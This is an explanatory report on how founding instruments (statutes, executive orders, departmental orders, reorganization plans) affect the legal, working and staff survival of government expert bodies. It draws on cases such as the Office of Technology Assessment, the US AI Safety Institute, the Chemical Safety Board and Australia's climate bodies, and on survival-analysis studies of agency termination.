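# Does a founding statute protect a government expert body and its staff?

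## Ways a government expert body is created, and what survival means

A government expert body is a public office whose main product is technical knowledge. Its scientists, engineers, economists or other specialists run tests, set measurement standards, or advise lawmakers and officials. Legislatures create some of these bodies by passing a statute, while presidents, ministers or department heads create others by their own decision. The legal act that creates a body is its founding instrument, and people commonly assume that a statute makes the body safer. The US Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Reorganization* (2017) suggests more cautiously that a coordinating arrangement between agencies "could be more durable across Administrations" if a statute set it up.

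Two American cases do not fit that assumption well. In 1972 Congress passed an act creating the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote technical studies for its members. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, and it closed, but Congress never repealed the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). The U.S. Code's *Office of Technology Assessment* (2023) still reads "there is hereby created the Office of Technology Assessment".

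No statute has ever established the US AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST (2023) presented the institute as part of its response to President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The institute stayed open. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the institute, under its third name, still had $10 million a year but had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

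The body with a statute closed, while the body without one still exists. Part of the explanation is legal. Biden's order gave duties to the Commerce Department, and the institute was set up "under NIST at the direction of President Biden" to support those duties, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Rescinding the order took away the institute's original purpose but didn't close it. The rest of the explanation is that "survive" can mean several things, and a statute affects some of them more than others.

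### Founding instruments

Every US agency needs some basis in statute for what it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's description of agencies as "creatures of statute". In this report, a statutory body is one that a statute specifically requires to exist. An executive-created body is one that no statute names and that an official set up under a more general power. The instruments below run roughly from the hardest to undo to the easiest.

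**A statute can establish the body by name**, as one did for the Office of Technology Assessment. The executive branch may not abolish such a body on its own authority; Congress has to pass another law. The case law is thin, but in 1973 a federal court stopped the Nixon administration from closing the Office of Economic Opportunity, which Congress had created. The statute protects the body only against what its wording forbids. In 1994 Congress created a Special Trustee in the Interior Department to oversee reform of the department's management of American Indian trust funds. Five years later the Secretary placed a deputy of his own choosing between the trustee and most of the trustee's office. The act did not forbid this, and the trustee resigned within days.

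Between 1932 and 1984 Congress periodically let presidents reorganize the executive branch by submitting **reorganization plans**, which for most of that time took effect unless one or both houses voted them down. President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency this way in 1970. A plan could also abolish a body created by statute. According to the U.S. Government Manual's *History of Agency Organizational Changes* (2020), a 1973 plan abolished the National Aeronautics and Space Council, which a 1958 act had established. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled vetoes by a single house unconstitutional, and the next year Congress ratified the existing plans by statute, so the Environmental Protection Agency now has statutory backing too. The power to submit plans expired at the end of 1984, and no president has had it since, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization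 Authority* explains.

**A statute that merely permits a body.** One provision lets the Secretary of Veterans Affairs create new offices in the department, and also abolish offices if no other law prevents it. An outsider could easily mistake an office created this way for a statutory body, because an act of Congress authorized its creation. The Secretary of Homeland Security has a similar power, but must give Congress 60 days' notice and cannot use it on units that a statute requires. Whether a permissive statute belongs above an executive order in this ranking is debatable. Such a statute gives Congress a firmer basis for funding the body, but it may do little to stop an official from closing it.

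A president can create an expert body by **executive order**, as George H. W. Bush did in 1990 with the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. A later president can revoke the order by signing another, with no vote in Congress. Biden's AI order, for example, lasted less than fifteen months.

**A department head's order.** The Secretary of Agriculture established the Food Safety and Inspection Service, which inspects meat, in a 1981 memorandum. Secretaries who create bodies this way often rely on the housekeeping statute, a general provision that lets department heads make rules for running their departments. Federal appeals courts have accepted that use. One upheld a board that the Secretary of Labor had set up to decide whistleblower appeals, although no statute had created it. A later secretary can dismantle a body created this way. The Minerals Management Service, which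 handled offshore oil leasing and regulation, was created in 1982 under the Interior Secretary's authority. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the department used the same authority to divide the service's functions among three new units.

**An internal agency decision** can create an expert body. GAO opened its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics office this way in 2019, in this case at Congress's direction. On paper, this arrangement is the easiest to reverse because the agency's management can merge or close the unit. Congress sometimes makes such changes harder. An appropriations act for fiscal 2017 barred the agencies it covered from shifting funds to create or reorganize offices without prior approval from the House and Senate appropriations committees.

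A body can move up this ranking after its creation. If it already exists by executive action, Congress can codify it by passing a statute that establishes it. Congress can also recognize it in weaker ways, by assigning it a duty, mentioning it in a law, or changing the budget to match a new structure. These weaker steps do not necessarily oblige the executive branch to keep the body open.

The law can also protect a task without protecting the office that carries it out. Congress often gives a duty to a department head, who hands it to a subordinate office, as with meat inspection. If a Secretary of Agriculture dissolved the Food Safety and Inspection Service, the Federal Meat Inspection Act would still require inspections, and someone else in the department would have to carry them out. An executive-created body whose work the law requires may be safer in practice than its founding instrument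 suggests.

### Authorizing a body and paying for it

A founding statute provides no money. In *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, Saturno (2023) distinguishes three kinds of legal provision. Enabling law creates a body and gives it powers and duties. An authorization of appropriations states how much Congress may later provide for a purpose. An appropriation, usually annual, lets the body spend money.

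Suppose Congress passes a Battery Safety Act. Its first section establishes an Office of Battery Safety and requires it to test new types of car battery. Its second section authorizes appropriations of $20 million a year for 2027 and 2028. The office now exists in law and has a duty, but it has no money.

For 2027 Congress appropriates $12 million. The office can spend only that amount, because the $20 million figure was a ceiling. For 2028 Congress appropriates nothing. The office still exists in law and still has a duty to test batteries, because a failure to provide money does not by itself repeal a statutory duty. Officials cannot take the money from another account unless they have legal authority to move it.

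By 2029 the authorization of appropriations has expired, but Congress appropriates $15 million. The office can spend all of it, because the requirement that authorization come first is a rule of House and Senate procedure. A member can object while the bill is under debate, but the appropriation is valid once it becomes law.

An expired authorization of appropriations is weak evidence that a body is in trouble. Tollestrup, in a paper for the Senate Budget Committee, points out that this authorization can lapse while the underlying authority to run the program continues. Some Treasury Department programs receive money despite never having had an explicit authorization of appropriations, according to *Budget Process*, a document on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website.

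Executive-created bodies can be harder to fund because, under House rules, an executive order does not by itself authorize an appropriation. Supporters of the appropriation have to show that the order derives from a statute. But Congress often gives an agency a lump sum for broad purposes, and the courts largely let the agency decide how to divide it. An agency head can therefore start a new unit without asking Congress for a separate budget line, and can later shrink it with as little notice. The agency head can likewise cut the budget of a statutory body that is funded from the lump sum. To protect that body's budget, Congress has to appropriate a stated amount for it each year.

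### Legislative and executive bodies

A body's branch of government determines who can harm it. The Office of Technology Assessment was, by statute, "within and responsible to the legislative branch". Its supporters wanted it there because presidents already had scientific advisers and agencies of specialists, while members of Congress relied heavily on those same agencies for technical advice. In the 1972 House debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

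The Office of Technology Assessment was a legislative-branch body. Congress created it, funded it, used its reports and later closed it. A president does not supervise such a body or set its priorities. An executive-branch body such as NIST answers to both Congress and the president. Congress writes its statute and funds it, while the president and the president's appointees choose its leaders and direct its daily work.

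A founding statute restrains the executive branch but not Congress, which can repeal the statute or decline to fund the body. Congress's closure of the Office of Technology Assessment is therefore good evidence that a statute does not protect a body from the legislature, but poor evidence about protection from a hostile president, the danger that most concerns supporters of an executive-branch body.

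### Legal, working and staff survival

Legal survival means the body still exists in law. A body created by statute survives in this sense as long as the statute remains in force, and one created by the executive survives until someone with the power to dissolve it does so. Working survival means the body still does its main work. Staff survival means its employees keep their jobs.

The invented Office of Battery Safety shows how an expert body can survive in one sense but not in others. Suppose the office has 100 employees and a new department head thinks battery testing is a waste of money. The department head cannot abolish the office, because the Battery Safety Act requires it, but finds a lawful way to dismiss 97 people. The remaining three answer letters and file the annual report that the act requires, and nobody tests batteries. This counts as legal survival, but not as working survival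 or staff survival.

| What happens to the office | Legal | Working | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department head dismisses 97 of the 100 employees and testing stops | Yes | No | No |
| The department head dismisses the same 97 and hires a contractor to run the tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| The department head moves all 100 to unrelated duties | Yes | No | Yes |
| Congress repeals the act and transfers the 100 and their testing to another agency | No | Yes | Yes |

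Working and staff survival come in degrees, so a yes-or-no answer can hide the difference between a body that lost a tenth of its staff and one that lost nine tenths. A body's functions can also continue after it is abolished. The Minerals Management Service ceased to exist as an organization after 2010, but the units that replaced it continued its functions.

For someone deciding whether to take a job at such a body, what matters most is whether the staff keep their jobs. That person may be giving up a university post or a company salary, and perhaps moving a family. Staff can lose their jobs even if the law that created the body stays in the code. Keeping the law is of some use to Congress, which could reopen the Office of Technology Assessment by appropriating money, without passing a new act to create it. The House tried this in 2019 by including $6 million for the office in a spending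 bill, but the final act provided nothing. Reopening the office then would not have helped the analysts who lost their jobs in 1995.

Working survival matters to a recruit too, since most specialists join for the work. But an employee whose project ends can look for another position while still drawing a salary, unlike one who is dismissed. Dismissals can also threaten a body whose legal status hasn't changed. In February 2025, a month after Trump rescinded Biden's order, Fortune (2025) judged the AI Safety Institute "effectively done for" because of a reported plan to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees.

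## How each kind of body can be legally abolished

Much of the legal protection in a founding statute comes from requiring an act of Congress to abolish the body. Closing NIST would take such an act. Firing hundreds of people at NIST would not have abolished its AI Safety Institute, but the Secretary of Commerce could probably have dissolved the institute without Congress because no statute established it.

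### Ending an executive-created body

An official who creates a body can normally abolish it, and so can that official's successor. The official needs no vote and usually doesn't have to give a reason. The Heritage Foundation's *The President’s Reorganization Authority* states that presidents may abolish an office they established, but may not reorganize the executive branch "in direct violation of an act of Congress".

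The simplest method is **revocation** of the founding order or memorandum, but this doesn't always end everything that resulted from it. The AI Safety Institute, for example, survived such a revocation.

**Dismissing the members** leaves the founding instrument unchanged. It works well against a board whose members do the work themselves, since the board can produce nothing without them. The board's legal status then becomes unclear, which a new government may find convenient because it can refill the seats later with its own choices or leave them empty.

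A committee of outside advisers can also end through an **expired charter**. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a committee that an official sets up lapses after two years unless an official renews it, so no one has to act to abolish it.

**Internal reorganization** is the least visible method. In 2003 the Secretary of Homeland Security moved the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on flights, from the department's airport security agency to its immigration enforcement agency. Two years later the department moved it back. The Congressional Research Service cites these moves, made without a new act of Congress, as an example of a secretary using a general power to organize a department. The air marshals kept their identity throughout, but a small group of specialists might not, because a department head can use the same kind of power to merge a unit into a larger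 one and drop its name.

### Ending a statutory body

Congress ordinarily ends a statutory body by repealing the statute that created it. The House and Senate must pass the same bill, and the president must sign it unless two thirds of each chamber override a veto. In the Senate, opponents can usually prevent a final vote on a bill until 60 of the 100 members agree to end debate, so 41 senators can block a repeal even if the president and a majority in both chambers support it.

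Congress can also write an end date, called a sunset, into the founding act. To keep the body past that date, its supporters have to pass a new law, and its opponents only have to block it. If the statute were permanent, the opponents would have to pass a law to abolish the body.

If Congress has not repealed a body's statute and the statute has not expired, a president can ask Congress to stop funding the body, but the request has no legal force. The Nixon administration acted as though its request had legal force when it tried to close the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran antipoverty grant programs. In January 1973 President Nixon sent Congress a budget with no money for the office, and its head soon told grant recipients to start winding down. Congress had already funded the office until the end of June and had required the programs to run until June 1975. A court held that, without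 new legislation, the head's plan to terminate the office was "unlawful as beyond his statutory authority".

A president also cannot transfer a statutory body's duties to another department. The Justice Department's own lawyers have concluded that moving a bureau's statutory duties between cabinet departments takes an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Reorganization plans and *INS v. Chadha*

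While reorganization plans were available, they gave presidents a third way to end a statutory body. Congress repeatedly changed the rules on how much a plan could abolish and how hard it was to stop. The Congressional Research Service traces the main versions of these rules.

| Version | What a plan could abolish | How Congress could stop a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | No agencies | A vote against it in either house |
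| 1933 | Agencies and their functions, but not whole departments | Only an ordinary act of Congress |
| 1939 | Agencies left with no functions | Votes against it in both houses |
| 1945 | Functions, and agencies left with none | Votes against it in both houses |
| 1949 | As in 1945 | A vote against it in either house |
| 1977 | As in 1949, except enforcement functions and statutory programs | A vote against it in either house |
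| 1984 | As in 1977 | No action needed: a plan failed unless both houses approved it and the president signed |

Presidents submitted more than 100 reorganization plans between 1932 and 1980, and most took effect. Many made only minor changes. But under the 1945 and 1949 acts, a president could propose to end both a statutory body and its work, and the proposal became law if Congress did nothing. A founding statute therefore gave much less protection in those years than it does now.

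The Supreme Court upset this arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about deportation. A statute allowed either house of Congress to overturn the government's decision to let a particular immigrant stay, and the House had done so. The Court held that such a vote, known as a legislative veto, makes a legislative change, which Congress can do only by passing a measure in both houses and presenting it to the president (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The reorganization acts had also relied on legislative vetoes.

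Congress chose not to keep lending presidents the power without the veto. Bunk's *Presidents May Not Unilaterally Dismantle Government Agencies* plausibly suggests that this was because lawmakers would not authorize plans they could no longer easily block. Under the 1984 version, a plan no longer took effect if Congress did nothing. That version lasted about two months, and President Reagan never used it.

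No president has held the authority since. Vivek Ramaswamy suggested in 2023 that the 1977 act still lets presidents abolish agencies, but Bunk calls that interpretation "appallingly fanciful". The Heritage Foundation, which is far more sympathetic to presidential power, also treats the authority as having expired in 1984. Reagan, George W. Bush and Obama each asked Congress to renew it, and Congress refused each time.

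Republicans tried again in 2025 with the *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025*. The bill reached the House calendar in January 2026, but by June the full House had not voted on it, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. It would let a plan abolish statutory programs, independent regulatory agencies and whole departments. Both chambers would still have to approve each plan, but under a procedure that limits debate, so 41 senators could no longer block one. That would weaken the protection of every statutory body in the executive branch, including NIST. As introduced, however, the bill renews the power only through 2026, so Congress would have to change the date for the bill to matter much.

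### The Cyber Safety Review Board and the Chemical Safety Board

Each of the three pairs below matches a body created by the executive with a statutory body in a similar field. Comparing them is a rough test of whether these rules matter in practice. The pairs can show what a hostile government did when it faced each procedure, but estimating a survival rate requires statistical studies of many agencies.

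President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work in 2022 inside the Department of Homeland Security. Its model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Its members, who came from government and from companies such as Google, reviewed major cyberattacks and published their findings. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, recalls that the board's 2024 report on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service found the company's security culture "inadequate". By January 2025 the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a campaign in which hackers linked to China had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies.

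On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the department's acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, signed a memo ordering "the termination of all current memberships" on its advisory committees. Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025) reports that the order took effect immediately. The order left the board in existence. Huffman invited the dismissed members to reapply, and the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee said the new leadership should be free to appoint new members or decide whether the board was worth having, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. In March the department announced that it was terminating its discretionary committees themselves, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates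 all advisory committee members*. Rosenzweig writes that in November 2026 the country still had no such board and no independent review of Salt Typhoon had appeared.

The Chemical Safety Board has a much firmer legal basis. Congress created it in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 to investigate industrial chemical accidents, though it didn't begin operating until January 1998. The president fills its five seats for fixed five-year terms, with the Senate's consent. In December 2025 its chair said it had fewer than 50 staff, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*.

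Trump has tried to get rid of this board too. He has proposed eliminating its funding six times since 2017, according to *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* (Sherwood, 2026). The White House budget office told Sherwood that the board was "an unconstitutional independent agency" and that it duplicated the work of the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety regulator. The board's staff reply that no other federal agency investigates chemical disasters.

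Congress has not agreed to close the board. For fiscal 2026, the House proposed cutting its budget to $8.2 million, the Senate proposed $14.4 million, and the final act provided $14 million. The House passed that act 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, but the votes are weak evidence of support for the board because the act also funded many other agencies.

The sixth attempt was a request for $0 in the Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027*. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would keep the board's funding unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). The board also kept investigating accidents. When a tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, in May 2026 and killed 11 people, its investigators arrived the next day. In September it published a report on an explosion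 at a Shell plant in Pennsylvania that caused $95 million in damage, according to Hale's *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (2026).

The CSB's weak point in 2026 is its vacant seats. Three of the five are empty, and Trump has chosen not to fill them. The board still appears to have a quorum, although Safety+Health reported that it does not. Under the board's regulations, when it has fewer than three members, the quorum is however many remain, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026). The two remaining members can therefore still approve a report if they agree. A single member could approve a budget but not an investigation report or a safety recommendation. Both members' terms are due to end in February 2027. If they leave then and nobody replaces them, the board will still have its statute, and perhaps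 a budget and staff, but no one will have the power to approve the staff's findings.

The same administration wanted to get rid of both bodies, or at least their existing members. It needed only one memo to do this to the cyber board, but six budget requests have failed to close the chemical board. Both outcomes are what we would expect from the procedures.

The two boards differ in other important ways, though. The chemical board is an independent agency with permanent employees and a record of more than 25 years of investigations, while the cyber board was three years old, was part of a department and drew on people with careers elsewhere. The chemical board also has unusual support from the industry it investigates. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, said it was lobbying the White House and Congress to keep the board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens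 Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. That support surely explains some of the board's success in Congress, but the dispute reached Congress, where the support could help, because of the statute.

A statute alone probably would not have saved the cyber board's investigation either. Huffman's memo removed the members of the Cybersecurity Advisory Committee on the same day, even though Congress had established that committee by law. Congress would also have had to protect the cyber board's members, for example with fixed terms and limits on removal. Kemba Walden, a former acting National Cyber Director, seems to have had something similar in mind when she told a House hearing that week that Congress should codify the board and make it independent of the department.

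Lawmakers have since proposed creating new bodies by statute. Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 for a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November, after a series of technology outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

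### Australia's Climate Commission and Climate Change Authority

The two Australian climate bodies are a closer match, because the same government came to power intending to close both and the same minister was responsible for them.

The Labor government set up the Climate Commission in 2011, without legislation, to explain climate science to the public, and appointed the scientist Tim Flannery to head it. Tony Abbott's conservative coalition won the 2013 election and took office on September 18. Within about 24 hours, the new environment minister, Greg Hunt, phoned Flannery to tell him the commission was finished. Flannery remembers a "short and courteous conversation" and doubts that the cabinet had met by then (Wilkinson, 2020, *'You b\*\*\*\*\*ds sacked me.' When the climate sceptics arrived*). Hunt said that closing the commission would save A$1.6 million a year and that his department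 would take over its advisory work (*Australian PM abolishes climate watchdog*, 2013).

The Climate Change Authority advised the government on climate policy, including emissions targets. It began work in July 2012 under an act of Parliament that provided for nine part-time members, including the country's Chief Scientist. Hunt started trying to abolish it at the same time, but he needed a bill to do so. Labor and the Greens defeated the bill in the Senate on March 3, 2014 (The New Daily, *Abbott stifled as senate blocks bill to scrap climate authority*, 2014), by 38 votes to 32 (Regfollower).

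The government introduced the bill a second time. By then the government needed votes from the party of Clive Palmer, a mining businessman, who was willing to repeal the carbon tax but not to abolish the Authority. Palmer also would support the replacement climate policy only if the government kept the Authority and had it report on emissions trading, according to The Guardian (2015). The second bill never passed, and Parliament of Australia's *Climate Change Authority (Abolition) Bill 2013 [No. 2]* now lists it as "Not Proceeding".

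According to Parliament of Australia records, officials told a Senate committee in a 2014 written answer that they planned to reduce the Authority's entire workforce "to nil" if the repeal passed, possibly through involuntary redundancies. The repeal failed, so that mass layoff did not happen. But the Authority's chair, Bernie Fraser, resigned in September 2015 after a public dispute with Hunt over the cost of Labor's climate policy. That year, RenewEconomy's *Ignored by government, shrunk by resignations* described a body that had kept its legal status while losing members and influence. The Senate vote is strong evidence that the Authority survived legally, but not of how many employees stayed, since people may well look for other work when their employer spends two years trying to abolish their office.

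This pair comes closest to isolating the effect of the founding instrument. The two bodies faced about equal hostility, and the government acted against both at once. It closed the executive-created body in a day but still had not closed the statutory one two years later. But the commission mainly educated the public, while the Authority carried out reviews that Parliament had required. Palmer also needed the Authority for a report he wanted.

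If Abbott had controlled the Senate as well as the House, his government could have repealed the statute within weeks. The statute protected the body only because the government lacked a Senate majority. A body's supporters can secure a statute in advance, but they can't ensure that a later government won't control both houses.

After the commission was legally abolished, its members continued much of its public education work outside government as the Climate Council, an independent organization.

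### The White House science office

The American science office is the oldest of the three cases and the weakest test of statutory protection. President Kennedy created the Office of Science and Technology in 1962 through a reorganization plan, to give the White House its own scientific staff. President Nixon abolished it in 1973 through another plan and gave its duties to the director of the National Science Foundation, who also had that agency to run. He also ended the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists, by accepting its members' resignations and appointing no replacements.

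Congress responded in 1976 with an act that established the Office of Science and Technology Policy in the Executive Office of the President, and President Ford signed it. The office still exists fifty years later. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists it among the science agencies that the bill would fund.

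The details don't show that the old office was abolished because it lacked a statute, or that the new one survived because it had one. The 1973 plan that abolished the old office also abolished the National Aeronautics and Space Council, which had a statute. Under the law of the time, Nixon could have abolished a statutory science office in the same way, provided neither house voted against the plan.

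The newer office has had better legal protection since reorganization authority expired in 1984, but it has hardly needed it, because no later president seems to have seriously tried to close the office. Its long life is consistent with the idea that a statute protects a body, but presidents have their own reasons to want scientific advice close at hand, and the office would probably have lasted about as long if they had simply found it useful. Even when a statute requires a president to have a science office, the president can still ignore its staff.

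## What studies of agency lifetimes found

Political scientists have studied how long hundreds of US federal agencies lasted. In the largest studies, a body created by statute was about half as likely to end in any given year as one created by the executive. Some of that difference may be due to the kind of body that gets a statute, rather than the statute itself. The figure is also a poor guide to whether employees keep their jobs, because the studies recorded when organizations ended and did not count layoffs.

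### How survival analysis works

Medical researchers use survival analysis to study how long patients live after a diagnosis, and the same methods work for agencies. The basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that an agency existing at the start of a period ends during it. A survival curve plots the share of agencies that still exist at each age.

Suppose 1,000 statutory bodies face a constant hazard of 2 percent a year, and 1,000 executive-created bodies face 4 percent. In the first year 20 statutory bodies end, and in each later year 2 percent of those still left end. After ten years, about 82 percent of the statutory bodies remain (0.98 to the tenth power), compared with about 66 percent of the executive-created bodies (0.96 to the tenth power).

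| Years since creation | Still alive at 2 percent a year | Still alive at 4 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 66% |
| 30 | 55% | 29% |
| 50 | 36% | 13% |

Halving the yearly hazard of termination reduces the share of bodies that end over a long period by less than half. After fifty years, 64 percent of the statutory bodies have ended, compared with 87 percent of the others. A phrase such as "half as likely to be terminated" therefore needs a time period. In these studies, it nearly always refers to the yearly hazard.

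Statisticians call an agency right-censored if it still exists when the data end. If a data set stops in 1997 and an agency created in 1990 is still open, the researcher knows only that it lasted at least seven years. Leaving out such agencies would make agencies look shorter-lived than they are, because the only recent ones left in the sample would be those that ended quickly. Survival analysis includes them, counting each as at risk of ending only in the years it was observed.

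For example, suppose 10 of 100 bodies end in their first year. Of the 90 left, 30 are so new that the data stop before their second year begins. Of the other 60, 6 end in their second year. The second-year hazard is then 6 in 60, or 10 percent, and the estimated share surviving after two years is 0.9 times 0.9, or 81 percent. Assuming that all 30 new bodies survived their second year would raise the estimate to 84 percent.

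Most of the studies below use the Cox model, which estimates how much a feature such as a founding statute multiplies the hazard when the other measured features stay the same. A ratio of 0.5 means that agencies with the feature have half the hazard of otherwise similar agencies at every age. In this model the hazard can change with age, whereas it was constant in the example.

### How often agencies end

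*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), by Herbert Kaufman, was the first well-known count of how many government agencies survive. Kaufman found that 15 percent of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 had gone by 1973, according to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010). That averages about 0.3 percent of the original agencies a year.

The true termination rate was almost certainly higher. Kaufman compared two snapshots, so an agency that Congress created in 1933 and abolished in 1943 appeared in neither. Lewis (2002) points out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that the sample also left out agencies created and abolished before 1923, and that it covered only agencies inside executive departments, which may be safer than independent ones. Kaufman acknowledged that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

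Lewis avoided most of this by starting from creation dates. He used the United States Government Manual, the official directory of federal agencies, to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had been terminated. The article reports this as 62 percent, but the counts give 59 percent, as does a follow-up, Lewis (2004), *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*. Dividing the 251 terminations by the agencies' roughly 6,500 combined years under observation gives an average termination rate of 3.9 percent a year, about twelve times the rate implied by Kaufman's figure.

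Many New Deal agencies also had short lives. Boin and colleagues followed 63 federal organizations that began during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936. Just over half lasted no more than 12 years, and 16 still existed in 2007. Closures were frequent for about the first twenty years and then became much less common, so an organization that survived that long had a good chance of lasting much longer.

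All these totals depend on what counts as an ending. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Boin and colleagues counted every merger and every split. Some researchers in Britain count name changes as well. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed twelve survival studies and concluded that the definitions differ too much to pool the results. The difference between a 59 percent termination rate in one country and a 71 percent rate in another may reflect only different coding rules. Comparisons between statutory and executive-created bodies within a single study are safer, because the same rule applies to both.

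### Statutory and executive-created bodies compared

Kaufman found no difference between the two types, according to Lewis. This is weak evidence against a difference, because he had only 27 terminations and his method had already excluded most short-lived agencies.

Later studies give estimates that can be turned into hazard ratios. In the table below, a ratio under 1 means that statutory bodies were safer.

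| Study | Statutory bodies compared with | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis, 2002 | All bodies created by executive action | 0.48 |
| Lewis, 2004 | The same, with more controls | 0.54 |
| Carpenter and Lewis, 2004 | Bodies created by executive order | 0.35 |
| Carpenter and Lewis, 2004 | Bodies created by departmental order | 0.52 |
| Carpenter and Lewis, 2004 | Bodies created by reorganization plan | 0.83 |
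| Boin and colleagues, 2010 | Bodies created by executive or departmental order | 0.65 to 0.71 |

The claim that a statute halves the risk comes from the top row. The 95 percent confidence interval is fairly wide, from about 0.37 to 0.63, so the data fit a reduction of anywhere between about a third and two thirds. The model assumes that every agency ends eventually, so Lewis reran the analysis as if the agencies that still existed in 1997 would last another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years. The estimates for fixed features such as the founding instrument shrank but remained statistically significant.

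Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalyzed the same data after removing temporary agencies and distinguished between kinds of executive action. Bodies created by a president's executive order had the highest hazard of termination, but they account for only about 9 percent of the observations. Bodies created by departmental order account for about a third, and they are the better comparison for a unit set up by a cabinet secretary. The hazard for statutory bodies is again about half that of bodies created by departmental order. Bodies created by reorganization plan survived nearly as well as statutory ones, perhaps because such plans went through Congress, but this comparison depends on the difference between two uncertain estimates and could easily be off.

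New Deal organizations created by law lasted 36.9 years on average, against 22.8 years for the rest. The eight created by executive or departmental order averaged 8.5 years. But in the Cox model, the estimate for creation by law is close to zero and not statistically significant, partly because the model compares organizations created by law with 30 whose origin fell in neither category. Comparing creation by law with creation by order, as the table does, shows a gap in the expected direction.

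That gap could still be due to chance. Boin and colleagues considered their 1,854 yearly observations enough for robust conclusions, but the precision of a survival model depends mainly on the number of terminations, and there were only 47. Their estimate for creation by law is so imprecise that it is consistent with both a halving and a doubling of the hazard of termination. The study doesn't confirm Lewis's result for the New Deal period, but it is too small to contradict it.

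In his 2004 paper, Lewis also estimated that a statutory agency's chance of surviving fifteen years was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than that of an agency created by the executive. He put the gap at fifty years at 20 to 30 points, but that looks too large, because the coefficients printed for his main model never produce a gap above about 14 points. The fifteen-year figure is therefore safer to use.

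William Howell and David Lewis's *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002) is sometimes cited in this debate, but it is mainly about how presidents create agencies without Congress and gives no comparable estimate of how long those agencies last. Lewis later cited it to argue that presidents can reorganize the executive branch more easily because the number of executive-created agencies has grown.

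Some protections that a founding statute can include seem to matter as much as the statute itself. Lewis estimated that agencies exempt from normal review by the White House budget office had close to a 60 percent chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 20 percent for other agencies. The chance was 35 percent for agencies whose leaders serve fixed terms and 25 percent for those without fixed terms. Agencies required to have members from both parties were more than twice as likely to survive fifty years as those without that rule. However, only 23 agencies had that rule, and agencies with one of these protections often had others, which makes it hard to credit any one of them.

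With other features held constant, agencies under a single administrator were about three times as likely to survive fifty years as those under a commission. Commissions with fixed terms and party balance were much more likely to survive than those without them.

### Age and changes of government

Older writers on bureaucracy assumed that agencies are weakest at birth and grow safer as they gather allies. Another school predicted that agencies grow less safe with age, because the politicians who create and initially protect them later lose power. Carpenter and Lewis proposed that an agency's risk of being abolished first rises with age and then falls.

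They argue that politicians learn about an agency mostly from rare, damaging events such as a scandal or a safety failure. Abolishing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so politicians wait for strong evidence. Few new agencies are abolished right away, because politicians still know little about them. Over the next several years, politicians find out which agencies are worst and abolish them. The agencies that remain have mostly given little cause for complaint, so the risk of abolition declines.

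The data fit this pattern better than either of the older theories. In one model, a shape parameter below 1 means the hazard rises and then falls, and a value above 1 means it only falls. The estimate was 0.74 (standard error 0.05). The timing of the peak is less clear. The paper's abstract puts it at five years and its conclusion at twelve, while the model with the fewest assumptions can't distinguish year two from year five. It seems reasonable to treat the first dozen years as the dangerous period.

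Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was large. This is surprising, because politicians often defend abolishing an agency as a way to save money. Carpenter and Lewis attribute the finding to the short-run cost of closing an agency, from severance pay and moving its duties elsewhere.

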